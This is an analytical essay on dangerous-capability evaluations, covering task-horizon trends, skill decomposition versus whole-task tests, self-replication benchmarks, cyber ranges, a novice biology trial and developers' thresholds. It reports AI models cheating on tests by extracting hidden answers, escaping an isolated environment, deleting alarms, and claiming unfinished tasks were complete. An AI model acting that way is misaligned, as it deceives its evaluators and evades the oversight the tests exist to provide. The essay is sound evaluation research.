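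| Estimate | Doubling time | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 10 hours |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 15 hours |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 17 hours |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 hours |

The measurements of individual systems are even less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI had only six tasks of that length. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and two of the marks in the table are above that limit. ErnestScribbler found that different assumptions about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At METR's faster pace, that equals about three and a half months of progress. A cautious developer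 might divide the mark by 2.3 again, which would lower it from 10 hours to about 4.

Progress may also be faster than these estimates. AISI reported that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of its trends. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 report in which METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the scores cover easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A developer cannot put the 1.9 into the formula, because the scores do not measure task length, but the faster rise is a reason to prefer the faster estimates.

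A particular ability can also appear suddenly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into a simulated company network with relatively strong security, while both Astra models broke in on every completed run. The test had taken five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that they could break into any well-protected organisation. But a developer who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to clear its successor would have been wrong about what the new model could do.

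*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that such measurements exaggerate what AI can do. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can score. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If a hazardous task is as messy as those research tasks, a margin based on benchmarks will be larger than necessary. A developer could therefore start further testing when a model reaches the 10-hour mark, and require evidence from messier tasks before a long pause.

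## Checking the decomposition against attempts at the whole task

The skill tests and pass marks predict that a system will be able to burgle the vault if it reaches every mark on at least one route, and not otherwise. Testers can check this by building a replica vault with nothing valuable inside and letting an ordinary person try to get in with the system's help. This whole-task test costs far more than testing ten locks on a workbench, so testers will run it on only a few systems, but that can be enough to expose a mistake in the list of skills.

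### Four possible results

| Skill tests | Replica vault | What to conclude or suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Gets in | The decomposition gains support |
| Fail | Does not get in | The decomposition gains support, often only a little |
| Pass | Does not get in | A missing integrating skill, accumulating errors or weak elicitation |
| Fail | Gets in | A missed route, or a skill wrongly treated as necessary |

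Agreement means little when nearly every system gets the same result. If nine systems in ten cannot get into the vault, an analyst who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about vaults. Tests are more informative on systems for which the decomposition makes a surprising prediction. For example, it predicts that System B, which is useless at three of the five skills, will get in by drilling, and that System A, which has a much better average, will not get in.

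When a system passes the skill tests but fails to break in, testers need to find out why. Suppose it plans the break-in correctly 80% of the time and picks the lock 50% of the time, so it should succeed on about 8 of 20 tries. If it succeeds seven times, ordinary failures in planning and lock-picking probably explain the failed tries. If it succeeds once, which would happen by chance only about one time in 2,000, the system has trouble joining the two steps, and the profile needs an integrating skill. Five successes would be ambiguous, because chance would produce five or fewer about 13% of the time.

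Weak elicitation can also produce a low score, and it is the most dangerous explanation to overlook, because an attacker with better software or a larger budget might succeed with the same system. Testers should therefore give the system more computation, better tools and somewhere to keep notes before adding an integrating skill to the profile. If it then gets in, the profile was right and the system is above the threshold.

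When a system fails the skill tests but completes the whole task anyway, evaluators should be able to see from the record of the run what it did instead. Sometimes the skill test was flawed, like the workbench test that failed systems for being bad at filling in forms. Otherwise the threshold was too high, and other systems judged safe because they scored below it may need to be reassessed.

### Whether models can combine what they know

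Researchers call a shortfall on the whole task the compositionality gap. *LEAD* (2026) defines it as the difference between a system's success rate on a combined task and the product of its success rates on the parts. The vault example makes the same comparison. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) instead measures how often a model fails a combined question when it can answer every part. Such a question might ask for the birth year of the person who wrote a book.

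A small Llama 3 model failed between 20% and 100% of these combinations, depending on the type of question. Larger models did better, but the gap was no smaller for the version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reduced the gap from 41% to 31% for DeepSeek and from 49% to 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the results still show that a gap can appear even in very short tasks, and that changing how a model works can close much of it.

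*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the gap. A model that practises single steps always starts from a clean description of the step. In the middle of a long task, it starts from its own earlier output and may be in a situation it never met during practice. The paper proves an upper limit on the failure rate for combined tasks, based on the error rate for single steps and how well practice covered the situations that arise later. Where practice did not cover them, a low error rate on single steps does not guarantee a low failure rate on the whole task. Testers could allow for this by starting some skill tests partway through a real run, with any errors the system has already made left in place.

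The same pattern appears in longer tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents, reports that agents often fail a whole task even when they make most individual tool calls correctly or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan. One likely reason is that they seldom notice and undo early mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, adds that models lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished work complete or drift away from the goal. It concludes that success depends on the whole system, including the software around the model, rather than on any single component.

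If so, an attacker might be able to supply the missing integrating skill by improving the software. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies harnesses, the programs that run a model and divide up its work. The paper trains harnesses on short versions of tasks and tests them on versions up to 64 times as long, with the aim of combining abilities the model already has. A developer who clears a system because it has all the component skills but cannot yet combine them is therefore relying on a weakness that outsiders may be able to fix.

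Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests cyber abilities at three scales: single tasks, paths through part of an attack tree, and whole campaigns with several possible paths. Path tests can show where a system fails to combine tasks, and they take fewer resources than campaign tests. Irregular reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to fix their own errors. It concludes that testing only single tasks will "underestimate operational risk", but the finding seems to imply the opposite, because a test that misses these failures makes a system look more capable than it is. Single-task tests underestimate the risk when a system fails them but completes the whole task some other way.

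### RepliBench, a test of the parts alone

For some tasks, nobody has built a safe and realistic version of the whole task, so testers have only the results for the parts. One example is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that spread across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) adapts fault tree analysis to divide this task into four domains: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there.

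According to the paper's abstract, *RepliBench* has 20 families of tests with 86 tasks in total. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of nine. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of its components.

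Ten attempts is generous for any step where a single failure would expose the system. If attempts are independent, a success rate of just 6.7% meets this standard.

AISI intended the benchmark to support claims that a model cannot replicate. A model that cannot do one of the tasks probably cannot replicate, though a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. The inference from failing a task to being unable to replicate requires every task to be necessary, and at least one may not be. The models failed completely at passing a customer identity check, which would block them from traditional financial services unless a person helped. But they were good at handling cryptocurrency and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, so they may be able to get the resources they need without passing the check.

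Some of the failures were not evidence of inability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to replicate and persist. An average of 60% overstates how close they were, because replication requires completing every stage in sequence without detection. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and warned that even a perfect score on the simplified tasks would not guarantee success at the real ones. The models are now more than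 a year old, so AISI's judgment of what models can do may no longer hold, but its warning about the tests still applies.

### The 32-step network

For cyberattacks, AISI can compare results on narrow tasks, which test single skills, with results on something closer to a whole attack. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can gain that access.

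In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks but finished only 3 of 10 runs on the range. It was the first model to finish any. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model finished 6 of 10. That summer, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's American counterpart, added results for a Chinese model.

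| Model | Report | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July, the best two models had finished 6 and 7 of their 10 runs, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The improvement between Mythos Preview's two checkpoints may be partly luck, however, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a rate from 26% to 88%.

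Scores on the narrow tasks reached their maximum before scores on the range did. Mythos Preview completed the six longest narrow tasks every time, even under AISI's tight limit on computation. This difference may reflect the range's greater length as much as any difficulty in combining skills, since the longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours and the range takes 20.

A comparison between two models gives better evidence that the narrow tasks leave something out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at every level of difficulty, but on the range it averaged 11 steps and Opus averaged 16. A threshold based on the narrow tasks would not have distinguished the two models. AISI considers the range comparison the weaker evidence, because it has few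 ranges, and it made no special effort to get the best performance from GLM-5.2.

It is also hard to tell why a model stops. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in April includes three complete runs, so the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. In each unfinished run, the model might have lacked a skill it needed at the step where it stopped, or it might have lost track of its plan. AISI notes that testers cannot tell which happened from a record of how far each run got. They could restart the model at the step where it stopped, with an accurate summary of the work so far. If it gets past the step, it had the skill and had probably lost track of its plan. If it fails again, it more likely lacks a skill the step requires.

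A second range, "Cooling Tower", shows that a failure is easy to misinterpret. Mythos Preview did not complete the range in April. The range is about attacking industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so its failure was no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

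Limited elicitation may still explain the unfinished runs, since AISI expects that a larger token budget would have helped. The software around a model also matters. In earlier tests on a set of narrow tasks, AISI's best program reached the same success rate as an unoptimised one with about 13% as many tokens.

### From a written protocol to the laboratory

In biology, skill at writing instructions turned out to be a poor predictor of success in the laboratory. AISI found a 4.7-fold increase (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) in the odds that non-experts using a model would write a feasible laboratory protocol, but this task involved no laboratory work.

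Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked whether such help carries over to practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so.

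The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the result is compatible with anything from models reducing it to about 2% to models raising it to about 17%.

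If models had multiplied the odds of completing the protocol study's core tasks by 4.7, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, which is well outside the interval. So an effect as large as the one on writing looks unlikely for these models and novices, but a doubling of the success rate remains plausible.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks to have more successes to analyze. They estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect was positive. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. These results suggest that the models helped modestly and that the main measure was too coarse to detect it. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished,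 so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

All three explanations for passing the parts and failing the whole could apply here. The models may have been unable to teach manual technique, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants may not have used the models' full ability, since 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. The models also lacked some of the component knowledge, since they often gave wrong answers about the materials for molecular cloning. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows whether more use causes more success, because people chose how much to use the models.

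Cell culture also proved easier for novices in the trial than the researchers had expected, and 55% of those without models managed it. The researchers had expected it to be hard because people usually learn its tacit skills from a mentor. An analyst who had relied on that expectation would have set the requirement for outside help too high.

Even this trial did not test the whole task. Participants worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, with materials and equipment provided, and never combined the tasks into one continuous project. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The models' poor performance is therefore weak evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

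### Solutions nobody planned

Whole-task tests can reveal missed routes only if the system is free to find them. "The Last Ones" contains a planted attack path, and its score counts steps along it. Zero Energy, the harder network that both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into, has no planted path, so the models had to find their own. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

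Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models went beyond familiar attacks by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Evaluators could easily rate such a system too low if their list of skills leaves out this kind of research.

But AISI's engineers had also misconfigured the network, giving the models more access to internal systems than intended. The result therefore shows what the models could do once partly inside the network, and is much weaker evidence about whether they could have got that far themselves. AISI plans to test the models from starting points outside and inside the network, which should separate these two abilities.

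Testers have to decide whether an unplanned solution would work outside the test. A burglar who gets into the replica vault through an unlocked staff entrance may have found a real route, since banks have staff entrances, but one who finds the examiner's spare key has only found a flaw in the test. How testers score such solutions can greatly change the result. In June, METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. One way it cheated on programming tests was to extract hidden source code that described the expected answer. Finding hidden information is also a useful skill for an attacker, so testers should record it even when they do not count the run as a success.

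The break-in at Hugging Face began in the same way. CSIS recounts that OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped their isolated environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. A test that gives a capable system a goal and lets it choose the method needs much stronger containment than a test of one skill.

Unplanned solutions can also build on somebody else's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had made in a system.

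### What the replica leaves out

Most cyber ranges lack an active defender, which is their most important omission. "The Last Ones" has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a noisy attack does as well as a quiet one. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over both networks in a pair of exercises when nobody opposed it. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no active defenders either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. For a threat that requires stealth, success on these ranges leaves at least one necessary skill untested.

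Other simplifications can make a test harder than reality. Zero Energy had no staff for an attacker to deceive and none of the neglected old equipment found in real companies. The Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Tests on real products are less artificial, and their results are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prescribed routes. The model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges or any in the top category.

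A replica can also repeat the mistakes of the analysis it is supposed to check. If the analyst never thought of persuasion, the replica vault will probably have a lock and a door but no staff, and System C will fail there just as the incomplete list of routes predicts. This agreement would seem to support the decomposition, but both results come from the same oversight. The replica's builders should therefore work from the task specification without seeing the list of skills, and the analyst should write down a prediction for each system before the first attempt.

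## How developers' published thresholds treat skills and routes

Four questions help in judging a published threshold. Does it fix the outcome and the actor? Does it allow for alternative routes? Do the tests cover either a set of skills sufficient for the task or a set whose absence closes every known route? Does the developer say how it combines the test results? OpenAI is a good first case because in 2026 it published definitions, scores and verdicts for two models that it moved to a higher level in cybersecurity.

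### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by defining the outcome, "severe harm", as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't specify a tolerated likelihood for that harm, so no capability threshold follows from the definition as the burglars' 10% limit follows from a tolerated loss.

The framework sets two levels of capability in each area it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new way to cause such harm.

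| Threshold | Who acts | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | A novice with the model's help | Creating known threats |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | An expert with the model's help, or the model with equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, *or* producing a known or new one without human intervention |
| Cyber, High | Not stated | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", *or* automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
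| Cyber, Critical | The model | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, *or* devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

Both cyber definitions join two alternative abilities with "or", so a model needs only one of them to qualify. A threshold should do this when a task has several routes.

The High definition is looser than the table suggests. It covers any model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and introduces the two alternatives with the word "including". A model that removed some other bottleneck, for example by writing thousands of convincing deceptive messages, could qualify without meeting either. Unlike the Critical definition, the High definition can therefore cover routes that OpenAI didn't think of, but this also leaves more room for dispute about whether a model qualifies after it has been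 tested.

The biological definitions specify the actor more clearly. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because, if each new model were compared with the one before it, a long series of small improvements could eventually enable a novice to make a weapon without any single model seeming to help much. OpenAI considers competitors' models later, when it decides on safeguards. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other company.

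The cyber definitions focus on the target instead. Neither specifies a success rate, number of attempts, time limit or budget, and experts could interpret "many" and "reasonably hardened" differently. A system that breaks into one well-protected network in 50 tries might meet the High definition or fall well short of it.

Two conditions joined by "or" in a threshold can be signs of the same ability rather than separate routes. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement covers either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one, so a developer that waited for the second would detect the ability only after months of faster progress.

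### Three tests for High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company turned its High definition for cybersecurity into tests. OpenAI reviewed past incidents in which either alternative in that definition had led to severe harm, and found that every one had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits (working methods of using a flaw), automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage on a large scale or avoid detection. It paired each skill with a benchmark.

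| Skill | Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About equal | About equal |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole attacks | Cyber Range, in simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The card calls excellent results on all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Each benchmark is therefore a blocking set with one member, because failing it is enough to rule out High. A model that passes all three may still be below High, but OpenAI can no longer rule out High by citing a failed benchmark. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, and OpenAI had judged them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as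 High because OpenAI could not rule that out.

This reasoning is sound if the three skills are necessary. OpenAI's evidence is that past attackers needed them. But those attackers were people, and a list based on what people did can easily miss a route that suits an AI system better.

The tests also fit the definition poorly, because a model can meet the definition through either alternative but must pass every test before OpenAI treats it as High. A model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws but unable to run a whole attack would seem to meet the second alternative, yet it would fail the Cyber Range and OpenAI would clear it. Even if finding flaws has never caused severe harm without the other two skills, as OpenAI could reply, the model doesn't have to supply all three. A criminal group that already runs large campaigns may lack only a supply of new flaws, and the threshold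 is too high for such a group.

It is also unclear exactly why one model passed and its predecessor did not, because the card's text gives no pass marks for the three benchmarks. According to the card, GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the operational consistency required for High, and CVE-Bench is the benchmark used to assess consistency. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three successes in 102 runs. If that difference decided the outcome, the outcome could easily have been due to chance.

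The Cyber Range separated the models more clearly, but it does not measure consistency. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so one that succeeds in 4% of trials would pass about half the time. This rule suits an attacker who can try again unnoticed much better than one who must avoid discovery.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found two unintended routes through the range. In one scenario it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log, used the key to delete the alarms and then finished the task. In another it recovered a password from logging traffic instead of breaking the encryption. OpenAI called both tricks realistic and fixed the scenarios. The model then solved the second scenario as intended but not the first, which counts as a failure in the table. Real networks also contain such oversights, so the final score may slightly understate what the model could do.

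OpenAI treated the model as High despite contrary evidence from an outside test. According to the same card, Irregular found that the model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, but solved nothing in *CyScenarioBench*, which tests whether a model can plan a long operation and recover when it goes wrong. A developer could have argued for clearing the model on the grounds that a serious attack requires this ability to combine skills.

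### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had been preparing for this decision for some months. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI judged the model below High but expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it was now planning as though each new model could reach High.

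On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, the kind of verdict it had reached on GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. This was a stronger claim because OpenAI now had to show that the model had everything at least one route requires.

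The most direct evidence came from tests that OpenAI's own security experts supervised. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the experts gave the model source code and standard tools and asked it to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened with extra protections. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. Asked to adapt its method to the official release, it succeeded after 12 more hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

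This matches the first alternative for Critical fairly closely, and because the definition uses "either", OpenAI did not have to establish the second. The tests do not settle how many systems count as "many", or whether the flaws covered "all severity levels", as the definition requires. In its announcement, OpenAI paraphrased the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which omits the severity levels.

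Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but OpenAI gave reasons to discount the result. In one task the model failed to use the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from its training data, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. On another new benchmark, based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

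Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. That seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents at its highest reasoning setting, and the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened". For example, Irregular's browser challenge ran with one of the browser's main protections switched off, so Astra's success there would not have been a complete break-in under ordinary settings.

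When a threshold depends on whether a model *can* do something, a verified success should outweigh failures elsewhere. OpenAI's verdict therefore looks reasonable even if Irregular is right about its own targets. The verdict would be easier to check if the framework specified how many systems a model had to break into and which protections those systems had to have.

Irregular's figures show that Astra succeeded in 52% of its runs on evading detection, compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The comparison is rough because the challenges and the software around the models may have differed, but there is no sign of improvement. OpenAI said that every severe incident had required three skills, one of which included avoiding discovery. The first alternative for Critical does not mention avoiding discovery. A model could therefore in principle reach Critical by finding flaws while lacking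 a skill that OpenAI had treated as necessary for High, which suggests that the company did not derive the two levels from a single list of routes.

### The same company, a different rule

OpenAI combines its results differently in biology. It thinks practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. It tested Astra on four sets of questions about this skill. Because the model refuses some questions for safety reasons, OpenAI also calculated each score counting every refusal as correct.

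| Test for High | Mark | Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four tests after the adjustment. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, even though falling short on one of three tests had been enough to clear a model in cybersecurity.

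The difference makes sense because the cyber benchmarks measure different skills, all of which OpenAI considers necessary, whereas the biology tests are closer to four measurements of the same skill. A capable model might fail one biology test by accident, so a single failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. But OpenAI does not say how many passes are enough. Astra passed only two tests before the adjustment for refusals, and readers cannot tell whether two would have led to the same verdict.

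Three of the four marks are the score of a human expert at about the 80th percentile, and the fourth is the score experts got when their most common answer to each question was used as the group's answer. These figures are convenient, but they do not measure how much knowledge a novice would need from a model to succeed. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials may change its conclusion, and that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

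For the Critical level, OpenAI used four prediction tasks that stand in for designing new biological agents, and Astra failed all four. It came closest on one task, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600, while on another it scored 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI set three of the four pass marks drawing on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting them was difficult. It concluded from the four failures that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical.

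That conclusion does not follow from these tests alone. Designing something new may well be necessary for the first alternative in the definition, in which an expert develops a new threat. But the second alternative includes a model that uses equipment to produce a *known* agent without human help, which requires no new design. The four failures therefore rule out at most one of the two routes. Clearing System C because it cannot drill would be the same mistake. OpenAI may have other grounds for thinking that Astra could not run a laboratory by itself, and says it is extending its assessment to more pathways, but the reason it gives is Astra's failure on the four design tests.

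### Whole tasks and smaller contributions

Google DeepMind began with a broader idea. Its May 2024 introduction to the Frontier Safety Framework described a critical capability level as the minimal level of ability a model must have to play a role in causing severe harm. "Minimal" suits a task with several routes, because the analyst has to look for the least demanding one. "Play a role" is harder to apply because it sets no minimum contribution. In a burglary, it would cover both a system that can only plan, if its partner can drill, and a calculator used for the gang's accounts.

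The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, avoids this by comparing the model with existing tools. Under that comparison, the calculator no longer counts, but the planner still does if the partner lacked planning skills. The definition therefore takes account of the actor's existing skills, which OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not. But the model has to make the actor "considerably" more able to do harm, and two evaluators who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether it does.

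Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the source of the "limit evals" in the first section, proposes "tripwire capabilities", which are abilities dangerous enough that a developer should have strong precautions in place before its model has them. A tripwire describes a whole task for a particular kind of actor, such as advising someone with little expertise on how to make a biological weapon. It does not need a list of skills, so there is no risk of treating an optional skill as necessary. The difficulty is instead in designing the test, a limit eval or something close to it, which has to leave the person and the model free to choose their own route. Developers can still run cheaper skill tests first, to identify models so far from the tripwire that the expensive test is not worth paying for.

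Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations on intolerable risk in 2025 that focus more on where to set thresholds. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, against a clear baseline, and after consulting people outside the company. A margin helps when the developer has chosen the right skill but measured it badly, but it does little when the developer has missed a route. For example, a developer could set its threshold for biological design at half the dangerous level and still overlook a model that can help someone produce a known agent.

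### Fixed rules or judgement

Under its framework, OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A model that meets one *may* have reached a capability level, but the test result does not settle its classification. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

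One worry is that the organisation that reaches the verdict would lose money from a strict one. Vague wording makes this worse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague", because it requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a requirement that would suit a model of any capability. The biological threshold has a similar weakness. It depends on "meaningful" assistance to novices, and the Berkeley paper on cyber threats singled out "meaningful" as a word that companies can reinterpret when their models improve.

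OpenAI was also changing the framework while applying it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, when Astra was at or near Critical, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The precautions may have been good, but a company is only loosely bound by a rule that it revises as its model approaches the threshold.

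Judgement has an advantage, however, because tests go wrong in ways nobody foresees. A fixed rule would have accepted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, even though the model solved one task from memory. It would also have counted refusals on the tacit knowledge test as ignorance, which would have changed the model's result from a pass to a fail. OpenAI dropped an older biology test partly because the name of a variable revealed that each question had only one right answer, and some versions of the model had noticed. The first and third flaws could make a model look more capable than it was and the second made it look less capable, but people who read the records could correct for both kinds of error.

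Developers also have reason to act before tests are conclusive. OpenAI treats any measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, since better software or further training may bring out more. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections without having established that the model required them. A developer that waited for proof would be waiting until the model had done something close to the dangerous task, which might be too late if it had already released the model.

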